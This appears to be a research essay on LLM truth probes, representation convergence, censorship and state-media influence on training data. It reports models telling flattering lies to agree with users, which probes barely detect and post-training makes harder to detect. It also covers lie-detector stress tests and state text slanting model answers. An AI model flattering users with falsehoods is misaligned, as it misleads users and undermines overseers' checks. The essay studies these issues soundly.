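If s is longer than g, this number is negative and the probe labels true negated sentences as false. If the two are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated sentences. Training the probe on both affirmative and negated sentences cancels s and leaves g.

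*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports all these cases at different depths of one 32-layer model. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10 per cent. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences classified almost all negated ones the wrong way round. The two directions were about equally strong at layer 12, and the general one was stronger in the middle layers. A researcher who probed only an early layer could therefore conclude that a model represents the denial of a massacre as true, when the probe had only responded to the "not" in the denial.

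Poulis and colleagues found a limit that is more relevant to doctrine. Truth directions were reliable mainly when the model could recall the answer, such as the location of a city. They transferred poorly to statements that require several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. The date of an event is also something a model can recall. But the claim that bad weather caused a famine requires the model to combine many facts, so a probe trained on city locations may not show whether the model treats that claim as true.

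### Does a shared truth direction mean shared beliefs?

After training on all topics but one, Bürger and colleagues' method classified statements on the remaining topic with about 94 per cent accuracy, and it did only slightly worse on German translations. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, and in a LLaMA model that had only been pretrained. They take this as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis.

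Bürger and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model on statements already labelled true or false. They found that each model has a direction that separates statements everyone accepts from statements everyone rejects. This supports the hypothesis only in a limited sense, because two models can both have such a direction while one places the official version of 1989 with the true statements and the other places it with the false ones.

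Such a direction may also capture more than factual truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. So a probe can score "Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor" as true in much the same way as a statement about the boiling point of water. Perhaps a model could likewise represent the official account of an event as true within official history, and a probe might not distinguish that from factual truth.

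The same probes almost completely failed to detect lies that a model tells in order to agree with a user. They scored about 0.55, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one and 0.5 is guessing. This matters because a censored model may be more like one that flatters users than one that is simply mistaken, since training has rewarded it for giving the answer that somebody wants. Post-training seems to make these lies harder to detect. In the largest model, probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on them before post-training and 0.62 afterwards. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so the information is present in the model, but the researchers needed labelled examples of flattering lies to find it.

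### True, commonly said, or said by this speaker

A model can better predict text from many authors if it represents at least three things about a claim: whether it is true, whether people commonly say it, and whether the current speaker would say it. For the claim that Paris is in France, the answer to all three is yes. A probe trained on such claims may be detecting any of the three, and we can only tell which by testing it on claims where the answers differ. The table shows what scores to expect if the model has learned the facts.

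| What the probe responds to | A little-known truth | A popular misconception | A rare falsehood that the speaker believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model represents as true | High | Low | Low |
| What people commonly say | Low | High | Low |
| What this speaker would say | Depends on the speaker | Depends on the speaker | High |

Marks and Tegmark ruled out one alternative explanation, the probability of the text, but they acknowledge that their statements cannot separate truth from common belief. For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is unlikely text, but it is both true and widely believed.

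*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares two sets of false statements on the same topics in models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin. One set contains errors that people of the period believed, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. The other contains errors they would have rejected. On the probe's scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The period errors scored 0.43 in a large Llama model trained to play the characters. Only 0.05 of this was due to the training, so the errors must have scored about 0.38 before it. One explanation is that the probe gives somewhat higher scores to claims that many people have asserted. If so, a much-repeated official falsehood would also score somewhat higher in any model that had read it often enough.

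The speaker's influence is easier to demonstrate. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction in Google's Gemma 3 model, using yes-or-no questions about basic science and similar topics. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly, the direction reversed within a few turns, and false answers scored as factual. They then refitted the direction on examples that included opposite day, so that the instruction no longer affected it.

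The refitted direction still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions related to the conversation. After the model had described the spiritual power of chakras, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones, while scores for general science stayed roughly the same. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. A science-fiction story had much less effect than a conversation in which the model seemed to have committed itself to a position. The reversals were strongest in the largest of the three Gemma models and slight in the smallest, so greater capability did not prevent them.

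Sturgeon and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that instructing a model to play a historical character changed what it said but had little effect on the probe's scores. A difference in method may partly explain this, because they mostly placed the statement in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the vector at the model's own answer. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues report much the same results when they scored statements as the model's own. The models and topics also differed, and it is not yet clear which difference matters.

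Heavier training did move the scores. A method that trains a character's outlook into the model raised the scores of the period errors by 0.12. When challenged, the model then defended those errors 62 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent after simple training on the character's answers. Further training that made a model broadly malicious raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. How deep a change goes therefore depends on the kind of training as well as on whether the model can give the character's answers.

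In the most systematic comparison, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play fifteen characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They tested eight existing probes on nearly 9,000 answers. In another version of the test, they placed true and false answers after the same instructions, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the character's instructions. Many of the probes failed, especially in this version.

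Three further tests helped explain why. In the first, earlier examples made a false answer more probable than the true one. In the second, the instructions described a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. In the third, only a wrong answer obeyed the formatting rule, so "[11]" complied and the correct "(13)" did not. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test, which means it was partly tracking probability, the character's belief or obedience. A new probe passed all three. It was trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, so truth and obedience did not always coincide in its training data.

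Von Klinski and colleagues' method needs one change before anyone applies it to a censored model. They define a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and they keep only questions that the assistant answers correctly. But the state has trained a censored model's assistant character, so if that character consistently recites the official version, the definition comes close to counting that version as the model's belief. The researcher must therefore leave the model's own answers on contested topics out of the definition and rely on facts that the state has not censored.

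A truth probe that disagrees with the facts may still correctly measure what a model believes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that truth probes predict whether a model will retract a wrong answer, and suggests that they capture the model's own judgement more than truth itself.

### A test for contested facts

No experiment described so far compares several models on the facts a state disputes while controlling for all these confounders. The following design would do both.

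1. **Statements.** Choose several hundred factual claims that the state disputes or asserts, and write each with its denial. Match every claim with an undisputed one of the same form, length and approximate familiarity, such as a claim about casualties in an event that no government censors. Include official claims that are true, so that "official" does not simply coincide with "false". Also include false claims on the same topics that the state does not make, following the comparison that Sturgeon and colleagues used for historical errors. Little-known truths and popular misconceptions would separate truth from common belief.

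2. **Models.** Use several models from different countries, with versions from before and after post-training where these are public. A difference that appears only after post-training points to the assistant's training and not to the pretraining text.

3. **Similarity.** Calculate mKNN separately for contested and undisputed statements, with equal numbers of each, since the score depends on the size of the sample. Calibrate by shuffling statements within each topic. An ordinary shuffle would give two models credit for agreeing that a sentence is about 1989, whereas a shuffle within the topic gives credit only for finer agreement.

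4. **Probes.** Train a separate probe for each model, only on undisputed facts, both affirmative and negated. Repeat this at several layers and discard any probe that fails the tests for probability, speaker and obedience. If the probe gives a statement the raw score r, rescale it with the average scores of held-out false and true statements, r_F and r_T:

   z = (r − r_F) / (r_T − r_F)

The next step is to calculate D = z(claim) − z(denial) for each contested claim. A positive D means the model represents the claim as truer than its denial, and the subtraction removes anything the two sentences share, such as their topic.

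5. **Contexts.** Measure D with no special prompt, with a party spokesman as the speaker, with a foreign historian as the speaker, and after a long conversation in which the model has defended the official version. Lampinen and colleagues' results mean that it is not enough to check that the probe still works on general science, because scores for the disputed topic can reverse while those for science do not.

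6. **Use.** Shift the model's vectors along the probe's direction and see whether its answers to indirect questions change, such as its estimate of hospital admissions in Beijing that week. This would supply the evidence about function that Landau and Keren ask for.

If the convergence argument is right, D should be negative for false official claims in every capable model, whatever the model outputs, and about as negative as for undisputed falsehoods. If a state has succeeded in training its doctrine into a model, D should be positive for those claims in that model, in every context, and negative in models from elsewhere. It should also keep its normal values for undisputed facts. If D stays near zero, the model may simply have learned nothing about the event. A lower similarity score for contested statements would show that the models organise the topic differently, but only D could indicate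 whether each model treats the official claims as true or false.

The hardest part is showing that a probe trained on undisputed facts still works on disputed ones. Researchers can't check this directly on the disputed claims without assuming what the model believes about them. They could instead test the probe on claims that other governments dispute, using models that answer freely about those claims and so reveal their view. If the probe failed there, researchers would have no reason to trust its result for Tiananmen.

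## Do models still converge when their training texts tell different stories?

Most measurements so far compare models trained on similar sources. A state that wants its own doctrine in a model would train it on different text, with some events missing and others rewritten. Whether that model would still converge with the rest depends on why models converge. Huh and colleagues argue mathematically that models converge on reality, but their argument holds only if the training data meet a condition that censored text does not.

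### What the derivation assumes

Huh and colleagues imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events. An observation, such as a photograph or a sentence, is what a fixed rule produces from an event. Two observations occur together if their events happen within the same short period. P(a, b) is the probability that observations a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities that each one occurs at all.

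The learner in the derivation is contrastive, which means that it learns to tell pairs that really occurred together from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation a vector and uses the inner product of two vectors as its score for the pair. By Bayes' rule, the best possible score depends on how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. The logarithm of that ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

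PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

A PMI of 0 means that a and b occur together exactly as often as unrelated things would, and a positive value means that they do so more often. With enough data, and in a world smooth enough for vectors to reproduce every PMI value at once, the learner arrives at

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

where c is the same for all pairs. The left-hand side is the kernel from the earlier comparison of models. So the learner's kernel becomes, up to a constant, a table of which things go together in its data.

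Huh and colleagues first connect the argument to reality by assuming that observations map one-to-one onto events, so that each event always produces the same observation and no other event produces it. Photographs then occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and their PMI equals that of the events. The same is true of sentences if they also map one-to-one onto events. A learner trained on photographs and one trained on sentences must therefore reach the same kernel, that of the events.

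Colours are a real example. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how they occur together in photographs and another from language models trained on text. Both roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive.

The derivation does not strictly cover language models, which predict the next word instead of sorting pairs. Huh and colleagues cite other work in which predictive models also learned which things occur together, and they describe their account as only one candidate for what models converge on.

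### What a censor does to the statistics

Censorship breaks the one-to-one condition between events and texts. If a city's newspapers print the same report of a calm night whether or not soldiers fired on a crowd, readers can't tell from the report which happened. If the censor forbids any mention of the night, the event produces no text at all. Scripted text also breaks the condition, because its wording depends on an official's instruction. The same event can appear as a riot in one newspaper and a massacre in another, and a new instruction can change the text when nothing has changed in the world.

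If the name of a square and the word "massacre" each have a probability of 10⁻⁵ and occur together with a probability of 10⁻⁸, they occur together 100 times as often as unrelated terms would (10⁻¹⁰). Their PMI is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. The table compares this value with the PMI under two kinds of censorship.

| What the censor removes | P(a) | P(b) | P(a, b) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
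| Nothing | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 |
| 99 per cent of passages with both terms | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| 99 per cent of passages with the first term | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.6 |

In the second row, the terms are no longer associated. The censor has barely changed how often either term appears, since only one in a thousand mentions of the square originally came with the word "massacre". The text still contains plenty about the square as a tourist sight and a place for parades. A learner trained on it would treat the square as unrelated to massacres, which is correct for that corpus.

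More surprisingly, the third row shows that removing nearly everything about the square leaves the association intact, because the few surviving passages mention the massacre at the same rate as before. The learner's estimate does become less precise. In the word-frequency experiment by Bangachev and colleagues, the noise grew roughly with the inverse square root of frequency, so a hundredfold cut might make the estimate about ten times noisier. A censor who wants to break an association therefore does better to remove the passages that make it than to suppress the whole subject.

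A PMI of 0 is also far from enough to instill doctrine, because the learner then links the square to neither a massacre nor a foreign plot. To create the link to a foreign plot, a state has to add text, as it does when its scripted news enters the training data.

Making this learner more capable doesn't help, because it would only reproduce the PMI of its corpus more exactly. A language model might do better, because it can combine many indirect clues that the censor left in, such as a curfew, a run of dismissals or a shortage of blood. The derivation covers only pairs, so it doesn't show whether a language model would do better.

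No real text meets the one-to-one condition. Even a free press leaves things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails for any source that loses information or contains randomness. They suggest a weaker version, in which a model trained on less informative data aligns with a better-informed one only up to a limit. That limit depends on each model's capacity and on the mutual information between their sources, which measures how much one source reveals about the other.

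They add that this cap on alignment may not matter in practice. For example, CLIP is trained on images and captions and keeps only the information the two share, yet it does well on many purely visual tasks. This offers little reassurance about doctrine, because two national bodies of text may share almost everything about chemistry, cookery and football, which would allow a very high overall alignment, while sharing nothing about the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989.

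### Two encyclopaedias in one language

Two Chinese-language online encyclopaedias provide something close to an experiment. China has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia completely since May 2015, and most people there use Baidu Baike, a similar encyclopaedia run by the search company Baidu. Baidu reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. Yang and Roberts (2021) report in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* that the site returned an error when they tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement".

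Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings that other researchers had trained on the two encyclopaedias, using Word2Vec for both. Word2Vec gives each word a single vector, here of 300 numbers, and places words close together if they often occur together. This makes it fairly similar to the learner in the derivation.

The researchers chose groups of words for ten subjects, including elections, surveillance and the Communist Party. They scored each word by its average similarity (the cosine of the angle between vectors) to a list of positive words minus its average similarity to a list of negative ones. One pair of lists came from research on Chinese propaganda and contrasted stability and prosperity with chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of favourable and unfavourable words. The effect size is the average difference in scores between the encyclopaedias divided by the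 standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

In the table, a positive number means Baidu Baike was more favourable. Values in brackets failed a randomisation test for a difference in the direction Yang and Roberts expected.

| Subject | Stability versus chaos | Favourable versus unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
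| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Surveillance | (0.09) | 0.73 |
| Historical events | (0.14) | 0.27 |
| Elections | (−0.27) | −0.33 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | (0.06) |
| Collective action | −0.66 | (−0.09) |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | (0.50) |

Most of the differences lean toward official doctrine. Yang and Roberts found gaps of similar size when they compared embeddings trained on Wikipedia with embeddings trained on the *People's Daily*, the government's mouthpiece. Baidu Baike links freedom and protest more closely with chaos than Wikipedia does, but not reliably with unfavourable words in general.

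Dissidents are the exception, since Baidu Baike was more favourable to them than Wikipedia was on the general list. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about dissidents. Two thirds of the 18 people they tested had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia, although Baidu Baike was 16 times larger. This looks like the third row of the earlier table, where suppressing a whole subject leaves a noisy estimate and no clear hostility.

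Next, they used each set of embeddings to train programs that label news headlines as positive or negative, keeping the training headlines and labels identical. On a test set of more than 12,000 headlines, the overall accuracy of the Baidu Baike and Wikipedia versions differed by little more than one percentage point at most. Yet the Baidu Baike versions rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and those about people the Party praises more positively. One of them labelled as negative a headline about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, which the Wikipedia version and the human coders labelled positive. Two models can therefore have similar overall accuracy and still have different biases on political subjects, as the earlier calculation about similarity scores would suggest.

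The two embeddings differed in associations and attitudes. A single vector for the word "democracy" cannot encode a claim that something happened, and the differences were among the smallest for historical events, where one might expect facts to matter most. Yang and Roberts could compare only words that appeared in both embeddings, so the comparison leaves out any term that censorship had removed entirely. They also cannot separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two sites, including who chooses to write for each. Still, their results show that the same algorithm can learn different political associations from two large bodies of text in the same language about much the same world.

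### Models that have read nothing recent

These word embeddings are much simpler than today's models. For larger models trained on separate text, the best evidence comes from historians and computer scientists who train models only on text from before a chosen date. These collections omit everything that happened later and contain errors that almost everyone at the time believed, though nobody censored them for the purpose.

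In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest language model they knew of that was trained only on historical text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court judgments. They also trained a twin with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on modern web text. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

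For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They tested it and several other period models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One measure was the improbability each model assigned to a description of the event, averaged over the length of the text. For the period models, improbability began to rise for events around their cutoff dates and stayed higher for later ones. For a modern Llama model, it was roughly flat.

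The other measure was whether a model could give the year of an event and say something correct about it. Talkie's conversational version did this for 34.5 per cent of events before its cutoff and for none after it. TypewriterLM did it for only 6.2 per cent of events before 1913, so its failure on later events is much weaker evidence that its training texts left them out, because it might have failed on them even if they had been included.

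These differences concern facts, and most are gaps in knowledge. Style also explains part of the contrast. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the prose of an earlier century, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern Chinese model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent. Attitudes very probably differ as well. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources, and Luo and colleagues say their tests do not measure social values.

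A model with broad training can also represent an older outlook as one among several. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that talkie did best at assigning probability to authentic period answers. Some modern models did worse than random guessing because they assigned higher probability to modern phrasing. But when the models generated their own answers, the recent model Kimi K3 scored 94.4 on questions of knowledge, and talkie's conversational version scored 22.6. This fits the earlier point about party editorials. Kimi K3 has evidently learned a good deal about how people in the past saw things without being confined to their outlook, whereas talkie has learned little else.

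### Could a model see past the errors in its text?

Scientific error is the closest parallel to doctrine in these collections. Before 1905, many physicists wrote about the luminiferous aether as an established fact, much as a state's newspapers all repeat one version of an event. But the same texts contained evidence against it, such as experiments that had failed to detect the aether. If capable models converge on reality, a sufficiently capable model trained only on these texts should at least doubt the aether.

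The available evidence does not come close to testing whether models trained on conflicting accounts converge. *GPT-1905*, the description of a 3.29-billion-parameter model trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, states that the model's knowledge includes Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon. That follows from the choice of text, and the description reports no measurements of the model's output on these topics. Levine and colleagues repeat the question, from Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

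Today's period models are too weak for a negative answer to mean much. Talkie and its smaller relatives have written a few correct programs in Python, a modern language, after seeing examples, but each was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, talkie turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The first serious attempt at the relativity question may require such a model.

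A positive answer would also need careful checking, because later text leaks into the training data, and a few pages about relativity could make a model appear to have discovered it. Talkie has picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a serial that started before 1913 and was catalogued under its first year. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a related physics model, reports that the project's standard model was trained on some text from after 1900.

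### Common data or common reality?

Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are closely related because their developers trained them on the web, either directly or through text produced by other web-trained models. When two newspapers print the same agency report, their agreement doesn't make the report more credible, and agreement between two language models may likewise add no evidence about the world. Tyler Cowen's explanation of why Chinese models "think like Westerners" is a special case of this argument.

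The existing measurements fit this explanation, since agreement is strongest between models trained on text, which are also the most likely to share training data. Bangachev and colleagues report signs that two models align better when both have trained on more data, but models trained on more web data also have more of their data in common.

Shared text cannot explain all of the convergence, though. Stitching works between vision models trained on different photographs, and the representations of vision and language models are more similar than chance would predict. Some of the shared structure therefore seems to come from outside any one dataset. It may come from the world itself or from human habits of description, since people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about.

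Talkie and its twin are well suited to separating these possibilities because they differ mainly in their training texts, which overlap far less than those of two ordinary models. Levine and colleagues compared the two models' performance but did not report how similar their representations are. A researcher could calculate the pair's mutual nearest-neighbour score separately for statements about subjects that have hardly changed since 1930, such as rivers and the bones of the hand, and for subjects that the old texts omit or describe incorrectly. If shared data explains most of the similarity between modern models, the score for both kinds of subject should be much lower than it is for two web-trained models. If a common reality explains it, the score should be lower only for the second kind and remain high for rivers and bones.

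Even a high score for rivers and bones could reflect a shared language, because both models were trained on English text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Comparing one of these with talkie's twin on translated statements would remove most of the shared language and most of the shared text. The paper also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Comparing its members would show how changing part of the training text affects what a model learns about everything else, which is close to what a state needs to know before it edits the record of a single week.

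## What does state-controlled media in the training data change?

A state can influence a model without training one itself. Its news is free to read and other websites copy it, so it ends up in the web text that developers everywhere collect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of this influence, five centred on China and one comparing 37 other countries. They conclude that state control of the media already affects the answers of American commercial models. They have good evidence that it affects the tone of those answers, but much weaker evidence that it changes what the models represent as fact.

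### How much state text do models read?

As known examples of state-coordinated media, the researchers used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages, and counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the matching threshold and judged that at least 85.6 per cent involved copying.

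About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 per cent) matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the name. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who filtered by web address would miss most of them. A similar search for text from the Chinese-language Wikipedia found a twelfth as many matches.

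Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were no easier to guess, since their openings had more possible continuations in the dataset. The models were therefore very probably trained on these phrases, although a model can complete a slogan by predicting the words, without believing it.

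### Adding scripted news to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three collections: scripted news, other articles from state-controlled newspapers on broadly similar topics, and Chinese web pages that shared little wording with state-coordinated media. They then gave every version the same post-training in English, so any difference between versions came from the added text. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than that of the base model, which had the same post-training but none of the added text.

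After 6,400 scripted examples, the new answer was the more favourable one almost 80 per cent of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the total was at most about 3.3 million, which is tiny by pretraining standards. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Part of the effect therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind.

The answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", show what the change looked like after 64,000 examples.

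| Added text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, and the central government holds the power. |
| Chinese web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government. |
| Other state-controlled news | No, China is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system. |
| Scripted news | No, China's socialist system is a form of democracy. |

The answer changes from yes to no, but the four versions give nearly the same account of how China is governed. None states that voters can remove the Communist Party from power. They differ mainly in what they call the system, and "democracy" can praise a government as well as describe it.

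The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. It weakened when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that ordinary post-training in the right language can undo some of the slant. Waight and colleagues also note that their models were trained on the state text last, and models tend to retain recent text better. A commercial model is trained on it mixed in with everything else. The experiment therefore shows a plausible mechanism but can't establish how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude.

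### The same question in two languages

If a model draws more on Chinese text when asked in Chinese, it should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers to hide the original language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. On average, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for questions about other countries, which is close to chance.

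With a larger set of questions and an AI model as judge, the Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer about China in 72.6 per cent of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The more capable model in each pair had the larger gap between languages, whereas one might expect a smaller gap if capability alone made a model's answers more alike. Answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party were also more favourable when the prompt was in Chinese.

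The comparison of 37 countries covers languages with at least 70 per cent of their speakers in one country, such as Vietnamese, Turkish and Swedish. The researchers asked about each country's political system, institutions and leaders in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more likely the answer in its own language was to be the more favourable of the two. Questions about the United States and China in the same languages did not generally show this pattern, so it does not simply reflect a tendency of some languages to produce favourable answers about any government.

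The result is still correlational, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with a controlled press differ from other countries in many ways, and people there may write less criticism online because they fear punishment, even where no official tells them what to write. Such self-censorship would also be an effect of state power on training data, but not of state-coordinated media.

Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of the studies on newer models and published the results on their project site. After two years of further development, every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed the state phrases much more often than the older ones did. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourability in the national language was −0.89.

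A model influenced by a state may favour it equally in both languages, so a small gap between them doesn't mean that the model is free of that influence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of the questions, whether in English or Chinese. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3 Max, another Chinese model, in a short test on Taiwan's sovereignty. Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, while 15 of the 17 models tested took inconsistent stances.

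### Does the slant come from the text or from post-training?

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) seems to contradict Waight and colleagues. Bladon and Bent compared seven models before and after post-training, using 79 invented incidents between two countries. In one incident, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. Each model had to choose which country's actions were more justified, and the researchers swapped the countries' roles so that only a preference for one of them would affect the score.

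Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed the clearest change after post-training, when the odds of its siding with China went from about even to 18 to 1 (from −0.15 to +2.91 in log-odds). Five of the seven post-trained models were more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

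The two sets of results are compatible. Waight and colleagues varied the text while keeping post-training the same, and showed that text can produce a slant. Bladon and Bent show that a developer's post-training can also produce a slant, perhaps a much stronger one. Their invented incidents leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and Bladon and Bent don't ask how a country is governed, which is where state text is most concentrated. They concede that the pretrained models may have had leanings that a multiple-choice question didn't detect.

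The two routes differ mostly in which developers a state can influence. A state can order its own developers to change their post-training, but it usually has no such power over foreign developers. Publishing text may be its only way to influence their models.

### What does favourability measure?

Nearly all of these studies measure valence, or how favourable an answer is towards its subject. Waight and colleagues usually measured it by comparing two answers, which shows how often one is more favourable but not by how much. A model whose answers all became slightly more favourable would score 100 per cent. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate answers one at a time, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

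*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that 15.98 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts framed a subject as the Chinese state does, compared with 5.85 per cent of answers to English ones. The share was higher for Chinese prompts in every model tested, but about five in six answers to those prompts had no such framing.

The questions are a more serious limitation. Waight and colleagues tested the retrained models with questions built from 19 templates, such as whether a leader did more good than harm and whether a country's courts are trustworthy. None of the templates covers whether an event happened, when it happened or how many people died. A model could therefore become much more favourable to the Chinese government without changing any of its answers about such facts.

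How favourable an answer is to the state can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. When the researchers asked whether China's local elections are fair and just, the version trained on ordinary web pages said yes and described a multi-party system. That is misleading, since the smaller parties China permits cannot compete for power. The version trained on unscripted state-controlled news also said yes, but its answer was less misleading because it added that candidates need government approval.

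The pretraining experiment therefore shows that a state can easily change a model's tone. It does not show that the added text replaced the model's factual knowledge of China, or that the model holds the official view. A simple follow-up would be to ask the retrained models how often an opposition party has taken power from the Communist Party in an election. If a model calls China a democracy but answers "never", the added text has changed how it describes the system but not its knowledge of how the system works.

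Waight and colleagues came closest to testing factual answers when they asked three commercial models at what age a child should receive a particular vaccine dose, using the main languages of 59 countries. Whatever the language, the models most often gave the American schedule. For doses where a country's own schedule differs from the American one, the researchers estimate that GPT-4o gave the national answer about 8 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of the language's speakers lived there, and 17 per cent if 98 per cent did. Language did affect the answer, but the models usually gave the most widespread version. The question never named a country, so the American answer was not exactly wrong.

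### One account or several?

A model that gives favourable answers about the Chinese political system in Chinese and critical ones in English may have learned both accounts and use the language to predict which one comes next. Results from the retrained Llama models offer some support for this. Scripted news in simplified Chinese had its largest effects on answers in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with it. It affected answers in English less than those in Chinese. If the added text had changed a single account of China that the models used in every language, the effects should have been more similar across languages.

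However, models also give different answers in different languages about facts that no government disputes. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly asked four recent models for simple facts and found their answers "systematically unstable" across languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models in six languages and found that larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

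von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, offer a different explanation for such failures. Models that read mostly English learn a great deal about the world but often cannot express it reliably in other languages. On this view there is one account with uneven access to it. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that consistency depends on language family and script, and that it runs into a bottleneck at a particular layer of the network. That could also help explain why the effects of scripted news spread furthest to related scripts.

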